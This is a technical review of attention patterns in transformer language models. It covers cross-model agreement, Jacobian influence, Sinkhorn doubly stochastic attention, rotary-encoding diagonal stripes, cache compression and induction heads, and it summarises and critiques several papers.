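Language models largely attend to the same tokens in a given text, even when different laboratories trained them on different data. Deleting punctuation and spaces raised the first figure slightly, so the similarity doesn't come from the models all attending to full stops or line breaks.

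Much of the pattern seems to depend on individual tokens rather than on what the text says, so the agreement doesn't show that the highly ranked tokens are important to the meaning. Maiorca and colleagues also compared the Pythia models, which share a tokenizer, on scrambled text. Without value weights, the models' agreement was 0.83 on real text, 0.72 on shuffled words and 0.60 on random tokens. The exact gaps are uncertain because the scrambled texts differed in length. Simple properties of words, such as frequency, predictability and grammatical role, predicted the average pattern with a correlation of 0.52, and grammatical role was the best single predictor.

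Models acquire the shared pattern during training. Pythia-410M's agreement with four other trained models stayed near zero until Pythia-410M predicted text better than a simple model based on pairs of neighbouring tokens. The agreement reached 0.84 by the end of training.

If we add up m_j over tokens instead of heads, we get each head's share of the model's total. Without value weights, all heads would have the same share, because each head has n rows that each sum to 1. With value weights, the shares differ between heads but are stable from text to text. One document's shares correlated at 0.95 with the average over the model's other documents.

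A stable measure can still be the wrong one for a practical task. Maiorca and colleagues compressed the cache of Qwen3-8B fourfold and divided the space between heads according to each head's value-weighted attention to stored tokens. When they measured this attention while the model read a text, the compressed model scored 61.1 on a set of long-context tasks. When they measured it while the model repeated the text, the compressed model scored 94.8, close to the uncompressed model's 95.4. Attention during reading was therefore a poor guide to how much of its cache each head would need later. The method for choosing tokens within each head was the same in both cases.

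### Comparing column averages with influence

Maiorca and colleagues also asked whether tokens that receive more attention have more influence on the model's output. They measured influence with the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of a function's outputs with respect to its inputs. For example, the Jacobian of 3x + y² at y = 0.5 is (3, 1), so a small change in x changes the result about three times as much as the same change in y.

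In a language model, the inputs are the token embeddings and the outputs are the logits, the scores that the model gives to each possible next token. The derivatives of the logits at position i with respect to the embedding of token j form a block J_ij. The size of a block, ‖J_ij‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The influence of token j is its share of the total size:

influence_j = Σ_i ‖J_ij‖ / Σ_k Σ_i ‖J_ik‖

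Calculating every block takes a lot of compute, so the researchers estimated a sample of them, using one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and 85 documents. After the same adjustment for position, influence had a rank correlation of 0.635 with the value-weighted column averages and 0.534 with the unweighted ones. When the two measures came from different documents, the correlation was 0.022.

A simplified model shows why the two should be related. Suppose there is only one attention layer and the attention weights stay fixed when an embedding changes. Each head then contributes A_ij W_V W_O to the block J_ij. Ignoring the value bias, applying this matrix to the token's own vector x_j gives a vector whose length is the value-weighted attention, A_ij ‖f(x_j)‖. The unweighted version omits the factor ‖f(x_j)‖, which may explain its lower correlation.

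Real models differ from this. Changing a token's embedding also changes its key, and therefore every weight in the rows that can attend to the token. Influence also passes through intermediate tokens and feed-forward networks. The column averages add up the lengths of different heads' contributions, even though those contributions could partly cancel. Maiorca and colleagues found little cancellation in four trained models, where the combined contribution was at most 17 per cent smaller than it would have been if the heads had written in perpendicular directions.

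Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that a linear relationship explains. For 0.635, this is about 40 per cent, which leaves about 60 per cent of the variance in the adjusted influence ranks unexplained. Without value weights, about 71 per cent is unexplained. These figures are rough because the correlations are averages over documents and the influence values are themselves estimates. Column averages therefore give some indication of influence, but they can be badly wrong for a particular token. The Jacobian is also an incomplete measure of importance, because it describes tiny changes to an embedding, while replacing a word is a large change.

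### Why similar predictions imply similar influence

Maiorca and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, two models that make similar predictions have similar influence profiles. The main idea is that two smooth curves that stay close together can't have very different slopes.

The theorem assumes that the two models' logits differ by at most δ, even after a shift of up to R in any one embedding. It also assumes that the models are smooth, in the sense that shifting an embedding by r changes a Jacobian block by at most Mr. In any direction, the models' slopes can then differ by at most

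2δ/r + Mr

for every r below R. The bound is smallest at r = √(2δ/M), where it equals 2√(2Mδ). With M = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, for example, the slopes differ by at most 0.2.

The theorem needs two more assumptions to get from slopes to shares of influence. Every prediction must depend on the latest token by at least a fixed amount, which keeps the total influence away from zero. The influence of tokens more than k positions back must also shrink towards zero as k grows, at a rate that doesn't depend on the length of the text. Otherwise, many small differences at distant tokens could add up. If all the assumptions hold, the difference between the two influence profiles goes to zero as δ does.

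The theorem concerns influence rather than attention, so it explains the agreement between models' column averages only to the extent that influence and attention are correlated. It also treats both models as functions of the same embedding vectors, whereas separately trained models learn their own. Maiorca and colleagues didn't calculate the bound for real models, but they found that influence declines slowly with distance, and that between a fifth and a third of it comes from more than 512 tokens back.

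The experiments agree with the general direction of the theorem. Across 26 pairs of models with a shared tokenizer, the rank correlation between the difference in logits and the agreement on influence was −0.88. Agreement on attention also fell as the logits diverged, but only among pairs with the same tokenizer.

Influence can also be measured in Mamba models, which have no attention. In four of these models, it had correlations of 0.42 to 0.47 with the average attention pattern of the 67 models, compared with 0.50 for influence in Qwen2.5-0.5B. This suggests that the shared pattern partly reflects which tokens are useful for predicting text, not only how attention works.

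### Normalising columns before rows

Softmax sets no lower limit on a column total. *Attention that does not Explain Away* (Ding, Fan and colleagues, 2020) calls a token "explained away" if its column total is below a threshold of 10⁻⁸. The name comes from a probabilistic interpretation of attention, in which each key is a possible source of the queries and a softmax row gives the probability that each key produced that row's query. A few keys may account for all the queries, leaving the others unused. In a head that combined the output of several object detectors to answer questions about images, most column totals were below the threshold.

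Their alternative, doubly normalised attention, divides each exponentiated score by the sum of its column and then normalises the rows. Here is a small example without a mask, in which both queries prefer the first token equally:

| | Exponentiated scores | Row normalisation only | Columns, then rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 4, 1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Row 2 | 4, 1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5 |
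| Column totals | 8, 2 | 1.6, 0.4 | 1, 1 |

Row normalisation keeps the vertical band at the first token. Dividing the columns by their totals, 8 and 2, removes the band because the division cancels any score term that depends only on the key.

Normalising the columns can also reverse which token gets more weight. Suppose the exponentiated scores are 8 and 1 in row 1, and 4 and 2 in row 2. Softmax gives the first token the larger weight in both rows, 0.89 and 0.67. Normalising the columns first gives the rows (0.67, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.67), so the second query now gives more weight to the second token, which changes the head's output as well as the plotted attention pattern.

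Ding and colleagues proved that, in a text of n tokens, every column total in their scheme is at least 1/n. After the first step, each column sums to 1 and no cell is larger than 1, so no row can sum to more than n. The second step divides each cell by its row total, which is at most n, so every column still sums to at least 1/n. After this step, the column totals generally no longer equal 1.

The guaranteed minimum column total is small. For 100 tokens it is 0.01, compared with an average of 1. A token with a column total near zero in one head isn't necessarily lost, because other heads can attend to it and the residual connection keeps its vector at its own position.

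The performance gains were also modest. Accuracy on questions about images rose from 69.50 to 70.01 per cent. The F1 score of a 24-layer BERT-style model on the question-answering test SQuAD 2.0 rose from 83.6 to 84.2. For headline writing, ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference headline, rose from 38.02 to 38.19.

Ding and colleagues also let models learn a mixture of the two rules. Training moved the mixture almost entirely to double normalisation for the image questions, and gave double normalisation more weight in every layer of the BERT-style model. Ordinary softmax got more weight for headlines, which fits with the need to ignore most of an article when writing one.

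### Sinkhorn's algorithm and Sinkformers

If we keep normalising rows and columns in turn, both sets of totals approach 1. This procedure is Sinkhorn's algorithm, and the result is a doubly stochastic matrix. For example, if the exponentiated scores are 4 and 1 in row 1, and 1 and 1 in row 2, the first column totals 1.3 after the first row normalisation. This total falls to 1.033 after the next column and row steps, and to 1.004 after another pair. The rows approach (0.667, 0.333) and (0.333, 0.667).

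Softmax and Sinkhorn's algorithm solve closely related problems. Among all non-negative matrices whose rows sum to 1, the softmax matrix has the largest value of

Σ_ij A_ij s_ij − Σ_ij A_ij log A_ij

The first sum is larger when more weight goes to high scores, and the second is larger when the weight is more spread out. Sinkhorn's algorithm maximises the same expression when the columns must also sum to 1.

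Sander, Ablin and colleagues (2021), in *Sinkformers*, replaced softmax with Sinkhorn's algorithm in several transformers. They proved that adding any row term and any column term to the scores leaves the algorithm's output unchanged, so unlike softmax, it can't turn column terms into vertical bands.

Because the row terms cancel, the algorithm gives the same result on a finished softmax matrix as on the exponentiated scores. For a model without a mask, a reader can therefore remove the vertical bands from a published pattern. The new picture can reveal differences between queries, but it shows weights that the model never used.

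The table compares median results for softmax and Sinkhorn attention.

| Task | Softmax | Sinkhorn |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising 3D shapes, Set Transformer | 86.3% | 88.4% |
| Recognising 3D shapes, Point Cloud Transformer | 92.5% | 92.8% |
| Telling cats from dogs in images | 79.0% | 79.5% |
| German-to-English translation (BLEU, higher is better) | 34.68 | 34.73 |

Only the first difference is large. In the translation model, Sander and colleagues changed only the encoder, which reads the German sentence without a causal mask. The decoder, which writes the English sentence, still used softmax. Three to five normalisation steps were usually enough, so training took only slightly longer.

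The product of two doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so the columns still sum to 1 when attention matrices are multiplied across layers. A rollout through such layers therefore can't produce the heavy vertical bands described in the previous section. With enough mixing, it approaches a matrix with 1/n in every cell, which makes the tokens' vectors alike by moving each one towards an equal average of them all.

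*Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* (Lapenna, Fioresi and Gharesifard, 2026) gives a bound on this collapse for networks made only of attention layers. After each layer, the remaining difference between the vectors is at most proportional to the cube of its previous size, as Dong and colleagues had found for softmax. The derivation applies when the scores are close to zero, where Sinkhorn's algorithm is nearly linear.

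They then trained full transformers without causal masks, picked random sequences of heads from successive layers, and multiplied the heads' attention matrices. Over the first eight layers, the Sinkhorn products stayed further from collapse than the softmax products in 98.6 per cent of cases for news articles, 78.8 per cent for cats and dogs, and 65.5 per cent for handwritten digits.

The advantage mostly disappeared in the token vectors themselves, where Lapenna and colleagues saw a clear difference only for the news articles. Softmax and Sinkhorn behaved much alike on the images. The two rules also performed equally well on products of random matrices, so making the columns sum to 1 isn't enough to slow the collapse. The benefit seems to depend on how the attention matrices in a trained model relate to one another.

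### Why a causal mask rules out double stochasticity

A doubly stochastic matrix with a causal mask has to be the identity matrix, in which every token attends only to itself. The proof goes through the matrix one row at a time:

1. Row 1 has only one permitted cell, so A_11 = 1.
2. Column 1 must also sum to 1 and no weight can be negative, so every other cell in column 1 is 0.
3. Row 2 can use only columns 1 and 2. Its cell in column 1 is 0, so A_22 = 1, and every other cell in column 2 is then 0.
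4. The same reasoning gives A_33 = 1, and so on to the last row.

Under a causal mask, a head with fully doubly stochastic attention can't move any information between tokens, so a causal language model can't use it. Sinkhorn's algorithm approaches this state gradually. In a text of two tokens with equal scores, the second token gives the first a weight of 1/2 after one row normalisation, then 1/4, 1/6 and 1/8 after further rounds. Stopping early leaves some attention between tokens, but each extra round removes more of it.

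Even a single column normalisation makes the weights at position i depend on tokens after i, including the one the model is supposed to predict, because the sum of column j includes scores from every later query that can attend to token j. When the model generates text, each new token would also change the weights in all the earlier rows. Ding and colleagues kept softmax in the decoder of their main model, as Sander and colleagues did for translation.

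In their analysis of influence, Maiorca and colleagues argue for ignoring indirect routes between tokens. Part of their argument would hold if later layers gave every token the same column total, but they acknowledge that this is impossible under a causal mask. The only masked attention matrix with equal column totals is the identity matrix, and softmax can't produce it because it gives every permitted cell a positive weight.

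### Column totals during training

Sander and colleagues chose double stochasticity partly because ordinary softmax models seemed to approach it during training. They tracked the column totals of an image model, a translation model and a model of 3D shapes, and found that most totals moved close to 1. When they replaced softmax with Sinkhorn's algorithm in the encoder of a trained translation model, without retraining it, the BLEU score fell only from 34.43 to 33.81. This small drop is consistent with the encoder's attention already being nearly doubly stochastic.

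Column totals are very uneven in language models with strong attention sinks. If the first token receives 80 per cent of the attention in a text of 1,000 tokens, as the average for Llama 405B suggests, its column total is 800 and the other 999 columns average 0.2. Under a causal mask, column totals could all approach 1 only if each token attended almost entirely to itself.

Some models without a mask also have very uneven columns, so the mask can't be the whole explanation. In BERT's middle layers, the two separators receive more than half of all attention, so in a 128-token input the other columns average about 0.5 or less. In the image-question model that Ding and colleagues studied, most column totals were near zero after training with softmax. The drift that Sander and colleagues found in their three models is therefore not a general effect of training. Their results support Sinkhorn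 attention mainly for models whose columns are already fairly even, where the extra constraint changes the least.

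## Diagonal stripes in models with rotary position encoding

Averaging an attention matrix along its diagonals instead of its columns gives the head's average attention at each distance. In some heads, most of the attention lies on one diagonal, forming a stripe, so each token attends mainly to the token a fixed number of positions back. A head with a stripe at distance 1 supplies the first step of an induction head, which the next section covers.

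Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which most recent language models use, makes the dot product between a query and a key depend on the distance between their tokens.

### How rotation turns distance into a score

Rotary encoding splits the d coordinates of each query and key into d/2 pairs and treats each pair as a vector in a plane. At position i, it rotates pair ℓ by iθ_ℓ. The frequencies θ_ℓ are fixed in advance, often as 10000^(−2ℓ/d). With that choice, in a head with 128 coordinates, the fastest pair completes a turn in about six tokens and the slowest takes more than 50,000.

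The dot product of two arrows depends on the angle between them. The query's arrow turns by iθ_ℓ and the key's by jθ_ℓ, so the angle between them changes by (i − j)θ_ℓ. Adding up all the pairs gives

s_ij = Σ_ℓ A_ℓ cos(θ_ℓ(i − j) + φ_ℓ)

Here A_ℓ is the product of the two arrows' lengths, divided by √d, and φ_ℓ is the angle between them before rotation. A_ℓ and φ_ℓ normally depend on the tokens. If they are the same for every query-key pair, the score depends only on the distance between the two positions, and any peak in the sum appears as a diagonal stripe.

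Suppose a head uses three pairs of dimensions that rotate once every 7, 10 and 16 tokens, with angles φ_ℓ such that all three cosines equal 1 at distance 3.

| Distance | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 13 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-token pair | −0.90 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 1.00 |
| 10-token pair | −0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.81 | −0.31 | −0.31 | 1.00 | −0.81 |
| 16-token pair | 0.38 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.38 | −0.92 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
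| Sum | −0.83 | 2.36 | 3.00 | 2.36 | −0.83 | −0.23 | −0.61 | 0.90 |

The cosines reinforce one another at distance 3 and partly cancel at other distances. If A_ℓ is 6 for each pair, the token at distance 3 gets a weight of 0.96 in row 20, and its two neighbours get 0.02 each. If a head uses only the fastest pair, with A_ℓ = 18, it has three stripes, at distances 3, 10 and 17, each with a weight of about 0.33.

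Fast pairs also make the stripe narrow. One token away from the peak, the cosine for a pair that turns once every 7 tokens has fallen to 0.62, while the cosine for a pair that turns once every 16 tokens has fallen only to 0.92. A pair that takes 50,000 tokens to complete a turn adds almost the same amount to every score in a short row, and softmax cancels it.

### Heads whose queries and keys barely vary

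Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, argue that real stripes arise in this way. They studied Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and gave each head a slash score for every distance Δ:

slash score = average of A_i,i−Δ over all rows i > Δ

Each head's score was an average over 500 long documents, each cut to 6,000 tokens, and excluded the first four positions because of attention sinks. Heads that scored at least 0.1 counted as slash heads, while a head that spread its attention evenly would score below 0.002. All three models had slash heads at distances from 0 to 4.

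Cheng and colleagues ran the same heads on 500 sequences of random tokens to see whether the stripes depend on the text. The slash scores were generally similar or higher, and most stayed above half their original value. They conclude that the stripes are intrinsic to the architecture, but the test supports the slightly weaker claim that the trained weights produce these stripes whatever the text is.

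The explanation starts with the queries and keys before rotation. A matrix of queries has rank one if every query is a multiple of the same vector. Cheng and colleagues measured how close each head is to rank one by how much of the sum of squared singular values comes from the largest one. In each model, this share averaged more than 0.9 over the slash heads for the queries, the keys or both, and the average over all heads was lower. The lengths of the vectors also varied little, with a standard deviation of at most 12 per cent of the mean.

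When the queries and keys are both nearly constant, so are A_ℓ and φ_ℓ, and only distance can make one score differ from another. But the measurements guarantee near-constancy for only one of the two. If the keys are constant and the queries vary, each row has its own curve of scores over distance, and the peak could fall at a different distance in each row.

The hidden states and the weight matrices both have much higher rank than the queries and keys, so the lack of variation must come from how they combine. Cheng and colleagues found that the token embeddings in the first layer of Gemma and Llama lie near a cone, all making a similar angle with one axis. The query or key matrix of a slash head mostly picks up the component along that axis, which the tokens share. The fit is close in Gemma and moderate in Llama.

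The paper attributes Qwen's diagonal stripes to large query and key biases. Under rotary encoding, the product of the two biases depends on the distance between the query and key positions, so it could produce a stripe on its own. However, the paper describes its measurements as showing that the biases are the smaller part of the queries and keys, which contradicts this explanation.

Cheng and colleagues tested which frequencies matter by dividing Qwen's 64 pairs into fast, medium and slow groups and leaving six pairs in one group unrotated. They did the same for the other models. Slash scores fell most when the unrotated pairs were fast, mildly when they were medium and least when they were slow. We would expect this order from the example, since slow pairs barely distinguish neighbouring tokens.

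### What the training theorem assumes

Cheng and colleagues also prove that gradient descent can produce a stripe in a small model with two attention layers. Each text in the proof alternates inputs with their labels (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on) and ends with an input whose label the model must predict. The labels are a linear function of the inputs, and the function changes from text to text.

The proof makes two main assumptions. The first is that all embeddings contain the same fixed vector, which puts them on a cone. The second is that the cosines of the frequencies that act on this vector add up to a pulse, with a high value at distance zero and a nearly constant value at every other distance up to the text length N. As a check, the researchers added up the cosines of the most active frequencies in the three language models and found a similar shape.

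Training then has two stages:

1. The first layer learns to give the previous token a weight of at least 1 − ε, where ε shrinks like 1/√N. Each label's position therefore receives the input that belongs to it.
2. The second layer learns to attend from the final input to the labels of matching inputs.

The theorem assumes that the first layer's keys are fixed and that its queries depend only on the shared vector. The head's attention therefore can't depend on what the tokens are, so training only has to find the right distance. These conditions are enough to produce a stripe, but the theorem doesn't explain why large models develop heads whose queries and keys vary so little. The task determines the distance. If each label came Δ positions after its input, the same reasoning would put the stripe at distance Δ.

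Cheng and colleagues also found fainter stripes at much longer distances, such as 804, 937 and 1,934 tokens in Qwen. To find these, they lowered the threshold to 0.001. Almost every head meets that threshold at distances under 10, so they considered only distances from 500 to 5,000. A head that spread its attention evenly would score between about 0.0002 and 0.0005 in this range, so the threshold is only two to six times the even share, compared with more than sixty times for the short stripes. The long stripes also persisted on random tokens, and either the queries or the keys were again close to rank one.

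### Patterns from queries that change slowly

In *Why Attention Patterns Exist* (ICLR 2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues start from a weaker condition. With their framework, TAPPA, they treat the rows of an attention matrix as a time series and examine when one row resembles the next. The main quantity is the cosine similarity between successive queries, which averaged about 0.80 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.86 in Qwen2.5-7B.

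| Pattern | Appearance | Conditions in TAPPA |
|---|---|---|
| Re-access | Vertical lines | Successive queries are similar, and one slowly rotating pair dominates the score |
| Sequential | Diagonal stripe | Successive queries are similar, and so are successive keys |
| Periodic sequential | Parallel diagonal stripes | As for a sequential pattern, with one fast pair dominating the keys |
| Seasonal | Repeats down and across the matrix | Queries and keys repeat every L tokens, and L is close to a whole number of turns of the dominant pair |
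| Unpredictable | Scattered bright cells | Successive queries differ |

The argument for the sequential pattern is short. Moving one step down and one step right in the matrix leaves the distance unchanged, so the rotation R is the same in both cells:

s_i+1,j+1 − s_ij = (q_i+1 − q_i) · R k_j+1 + q_i · R(k_j+1 − k_j)

If successive queries and successive keys each differ by at most ε, each step along a diagonal changes the score by at most ε times the sum of the largest query length and the largest key length. Scores therefore change slowly when ε is small. This explains why a stripe continues once it exists, but it doesn't guarantee that a stripe exists, because a head with equal scores everywhere also meets the condition. Small changes can also add up over many steps.

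The claim about unpredictable heads has weaker support. Yang and colleagues derive a lower bound on how much the scores must change when the query changes, and infer that predictable patterns require similar queries. But the constants in their proof make the bound zero or negative unless the new query is longer than the old one, so it doesn't cover a query that only changes direction. A large change in scores can also leave the weights unchanged, if every score in the row shifts by the same amount. TAPPA's seasonal pattern is an exception to the claim, since it is predictable without successive queries being similar.

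The formula for parallel stripes is easier to test. If one pair dominates, the pattern repeats every T = 2π/θ tokens. Yang and colleagues took a Qwen head with one visible diagonal, whose keys had a very large entry in a slow pair with a period of more than two million tokens. When they moved this entry to faster pairs, parallel stripes appeared, closer together for faster pairs. The formula gives a spacing of about 10 tokens for pair 2 and 18 for pair 5. Lowering the frequency base from 1,000,000 to 100,000 should reduce the spacing for pair 5 to about 15, and the stripes did move closer together. They faded at long distances, where queries and keys were less alike.

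For vertical lines, Yang and colleagues examined one head with an attention sink and found that a single slow pair supplied about 51 per cent of the total contribution to the score at the sink. This helps explain why the sink's score stays high as the distance grows, but not why the sink's key matched the queries in the first place.

### Tests on cache compression and pruning

Yang and colleagues also used query similarity to decide how much of a model to discard. They first compressed the key-value cache with an existing method, CAKE, adding a term that gives more space to layers with less similar queries. On a set of long-text tasks, Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.06 with its full cache. The extra term raised the compressed model's score from 47.19 to 47.21 with a budget of 512 tokens, from 48.13 to 48.43 with 1,024 tokens, and from 48.43 to 48.73 with 2,048 tokens.

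These gains are too small to be much evidence about the theory, but for a text of 32,000 tokens, the measure needed only about 9 megabytes of extra memory per layer, compared with 520 for CAKE's own statistics. On two of the tasks, the measure alone did as well as CAKE (53.93 and 53.80).

They then removed whole layers, favouring those with more similar queries. The largest improvement over ShortGPT, the method they modified, was in Llama-3.1-8B with 28 per cent of the model pruned, where average accuracy rose from 53.51 to 59.11 per cent. The two methods removed the same layers, except that ShortGPT removed layer 20 and the modified version removed layer 21. The result shows that layer 20 mattered more than layer 21 on these tests, but it is weak evidence for a general link between query similarity and redundancy. Neither experiment tests the conditions for particular patterns, because both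 average the queries over a layer.

### Where the two accounts differ

If all the queries in a head are nearly the same, successive queries are too, so the heads that Cheng and colleagues describe also meet TAPPA's condition for queries. But a head could also meet that condition if its queries drifted slowly through a text, so that neighbouring queries were alike but distant ones weren't.

Random tokens have no continuity between neighbours, so a head that relies on slow drift should lose its stripe on them, while a head with constant queries and keys should keep it. The slash heads mostly kept their stripes, which suggests that their queries and keys are constant. Yang and colleagues measured query similarity on two datasets of ordinary text, one of them maths problems.

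In one test, the rotation was switched off in a head with a clean diagonal, and everything else was left unchanged. If the queries and keys had been exactly constant, every score would have been equal and the rows would have become flat. Instead, a rough, broken diagonal remained, along with some vertical streaks, so part of this head's stripe came from neighbouring tokens having better-matched queries and keys.

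They then shuffled some of the queries among positions, which lowered the similarity between successive queries from 0.99 to 0.97. Shuffling identical queries would not have changed the pattern, but here scattered bright cells appeared over the diagonal. Small differences between queries can therefore change the pattern even in a head whose queries all point in much the same direction.

The accounts also differ on which frequencies matter most. Cheng and colleagues found fast pairs most important, while Yang and colleagues argue that a diagonal doesn't have to come from fast pairs alone. Their example, a head with one diagonal and a dominant slow pair, seems to support this. But a pair with a period of two million tokens adds almost the same amount at every distance, so if the keys are alike, softmax removes its contribution. The stripe would then have to come from the faster pairs or from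 differences in content.

### Stripes that move with the text

Methods that speed up attention on long inputs also provide evidence on whether stripes stay in place. *MInference 1.0* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a vertical-slash pattern, where a head attends mostly to a few columns and a few diagonals. For each input, the method first computes attention for only the last 64 queries, adds up the weights along every column and diagonal, and keeps the lines with the highest totals. It then computes the rest of the matrix only on those lines.

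Jiang and colleagues report that the positions of both kinds of line depend on the content of the text. In LLaMA-3-8B, the 4,096 heaviest columns on one input of 128,000 tokens held 96.8 per cent of the attention, but the same columns held only 83.7 per cent on another input.

In *VSPrefill*, Chen (2026) trained a small network to predict the important columns and diagonals from the keys and values. On two models, the method kept 98.35 per cent of full attention's accuracy, and at 128,000 tokens it ran 4.95 times as fast. Chen also attributed the diagonals to rotary encoding, but found that the patterns changed with the input. *FAST-Prefill* (2026) falls back on vertical-slash lines for heads without a clear query-specific pattern.

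These findings are compatible with the random-token test. Cheng and colleagues selected heads by their average weight on one diagonal over 500 texts, and a stripe whose distance varies between texts would mostly disappear from that average. TAPPA's seasonal pattern includes such stripes, with spacing that follows repetition in the input, such as lines of code or rows of data.

Dropping cells makes the remaining weights grow, as happens when a sink leaves the cache. If the kept cells held 90 per cent of the row's weight, their weights grow by 11 per cent. In Chen's tests on one question-answering task, accuracy was indistinguishable from that of full attention once the kept cells held more than 90 per cent of the weight.

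### Removing what softmax ignores

The slow pair in the Qwen head shows that a large part of a score can be invisible in the attention pattern. Subtracting each row's mean removes the part that is constant along the row:

E_ij = s_ij − (mean of the scores in row i)

Centring turns both (2, 1, 0) and (7, 6, 5), the scores from the first worked example, into (1, 0, −1). Centring the logarithms of the weights gives the same E_ij, so a reader can compute it from the attention matrix alone. But centred scores are still relative. If the third score in (2, 1, 0) rises to 3, the centred scores become (0, −1, 1), so the first falls from 1 to 0 although its raw score hasn't changed.

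Lee (2026), in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*, plotted centred scores for a head in LLaMA-3.2-1B. The main diagonal averaged about 1.5, and the first column averaged about 6.1 because of the attention sink. Vertical stripes also appeared at other keys that scored consistently high or low. Centring doesn't remove vertical stripes because it removes row terms but keeps column terms.

### Counting the components of the scores

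One can write any matrix of scores as a sum of components, each of which multiplies a profile over queries by a profile over keys. A vertical band that is the same in every row needs one component. A rotary frequency with constant A_ℓ and φ_ℓ needs two, because

cos(θ(i − j) + φ) = cos(θi + φ) cos(θj) + sin(θi + φ) sin(θj)

The stripe in the three-pair example therefore needs six components before centring, even though its queries and keys have rank one before rotation.

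Lee (2026), in *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention*, counted how many components account for 90 per cent of the variance in the centred scores, using 256-token passages from five books. The comparison was the matrix W_Qᵀ W_K, which combines a head's learned query and key weights. These are the medians over heads:

| Model | Coordinates per head | Centred scores | Learned query-key matrix |
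|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64 | 2 | 49 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 64 | 8 | 38 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 128 | 11 | 75 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 128 | 11 | 70 |
| Mistral-7B | 128 | 10 | 66 |

The abstract reports a sample of 5,888 key-value heads in five models, but the head counts listed for these models add up to 2,928. Lee's other paper gives 5,888 as its total for 16 models.

A text therefore uses far fewer directions than a head's weights allow. The comparison isn't exact for the four rotary models, because the scores include the rotation and the learned matrix doesn't. The centred matrix also covers all 256 columns in every row, including later tokens that the causal mask hides. Some of the concentration may reflect vertical bands. In GPT-2, one component accounts for 72 per cent of the variance, and a strong attention sink could produce much of that.

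Capturing 90 per cent of the variance in the scores does not mean capturing 90 per cent of the attention pattern. When Lee kept ten components and applied softmax, a median of 16 to 23 per cent of a row's weight fell in the wrong places, depending on the model. With 20 components, the median was 9 to 15 per cent.

Lee attributes the small number of components to language rather than to the weights, and conjectures that it is universal in trained language models. But in the first-layer slash heads of Gemma and Llama, the queries or keys were nearly constant over the whole vocabulary, so this kind of concentration doesn't require ordinary sentences. Repeating the count on random tokens would help separate the effect of language from that of the model's embeddings.

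The two groups also draw opposite practical conclusions. Lee argues that no fixed projection can compress the queries and keys well, because the important directions change with every text. Cheng and colleagues compressed the query and key matrices of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct and report that accuracy held up. A fixed projection can work if different texts use the same few directions, even when the weights favour none of them. Lee's figures can't show whether texts share directions, because Lee counted the components in each text without comparing their directions between texts.

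## Induction heads and the tests of what a pattern means

When a language model reads a block of random tokens twice in a row, some of its heads show a diagonal stripe in the rows of the second copy. The stripes in the previous section mostly keep a fixed distance, but this one lies 49 positions back for a block of 50 tokens and 79 back for a block of 80. Each token in the second copy attends to the token that came right after its match in the first. In the sequence A B C D A B C, the final C attends to D, and the model becomes more likely to predict D next.

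*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by two properties on repeated random tokens. The head attends to tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token (prefix matching), and its output raises the model's score for the token it attends to (copying). An attention matrix shows only prefix matching.

### The circuit behind the stripe

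One ordinary attention layer can't do this. The score for position j depends on the residual vector at j, which in the first layer contains only the token at j and perhaps its position. But whether j is the right place to attend depends on the token before it. Two heads in different layers solve the problem together:

1. A head in an earlier layer attends to the previous token and copies information about it. The residual vector at D now also records that C came before.
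2. The induction head's key matrix picks up this information, so the key at D represents "comes after C".
3. The query at the second C represents "C", which matches that key and gives D a high score.
4. The induction head's value and output matrices copy D and raise its score as the next token.

Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence of a different circuit in GPT-2. In this circuit, an earlier head attends from the second C to the first C and copies the first C's position vector. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to D. Both circuits produce the same stripe, so you can't tell from the stripe which one a model uses.

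The usual measure averages the weights along the stripe. For a block of N tokens read twice, *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) defines the induction score as

I = 1/(N − 1) · Σ A_i,i−N+1, summed over i from N + 1 to 2N − 1

With N = 1,000, as in that paper, a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.0007. Dispersion also lowers high scores. A matching key whose logit is 8 higher than every other key's gets a weight of 0.95 in a row of 150 tokens but 0.67 in a row of 1,500, so scores from blocks of different lengths aren't directly comparable. A head that puts 0.7 of each row on the first token can't score above 0.3, even if all its remaining attention goes to the matching token.

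### The experiments of 2022

Olsson and colleagues asked whether induction heads explain in-context learning, which they defined as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured it as the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. Their experiments are now mainly of historical interest because the largest model had 13 billion parameters, but a lot of later work uses the paper's definitions.

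"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 models through training. In-context learning rose abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, from less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) to about 0.4. Induction heads formed during the same period. Models with one layer never formed them and never gained much in-context learning.

Two things can happen together without one causing the other, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. They let each head mix a token's key with the key before it, in a proportion that the model learned:

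k_j → σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_j−1

With this change, a single layer can match on the previous token without relying on another head. One-layer models with the change developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than they did without the change. This supports a causal link between induction heads and in-context learning, though a large model could also use other mechanisms.

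Olsson and colleagues also removed heads one at a time. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all the in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. The evidence was less clear in small models with feed-forward layers, and they ran no ablations on large models. Removing most other heads appeared to increase in-context learning. The measure of in-context learning is a difference between two losses, so it can rise when a model gets worse at ordinary prediction and has more left to gain from the context.

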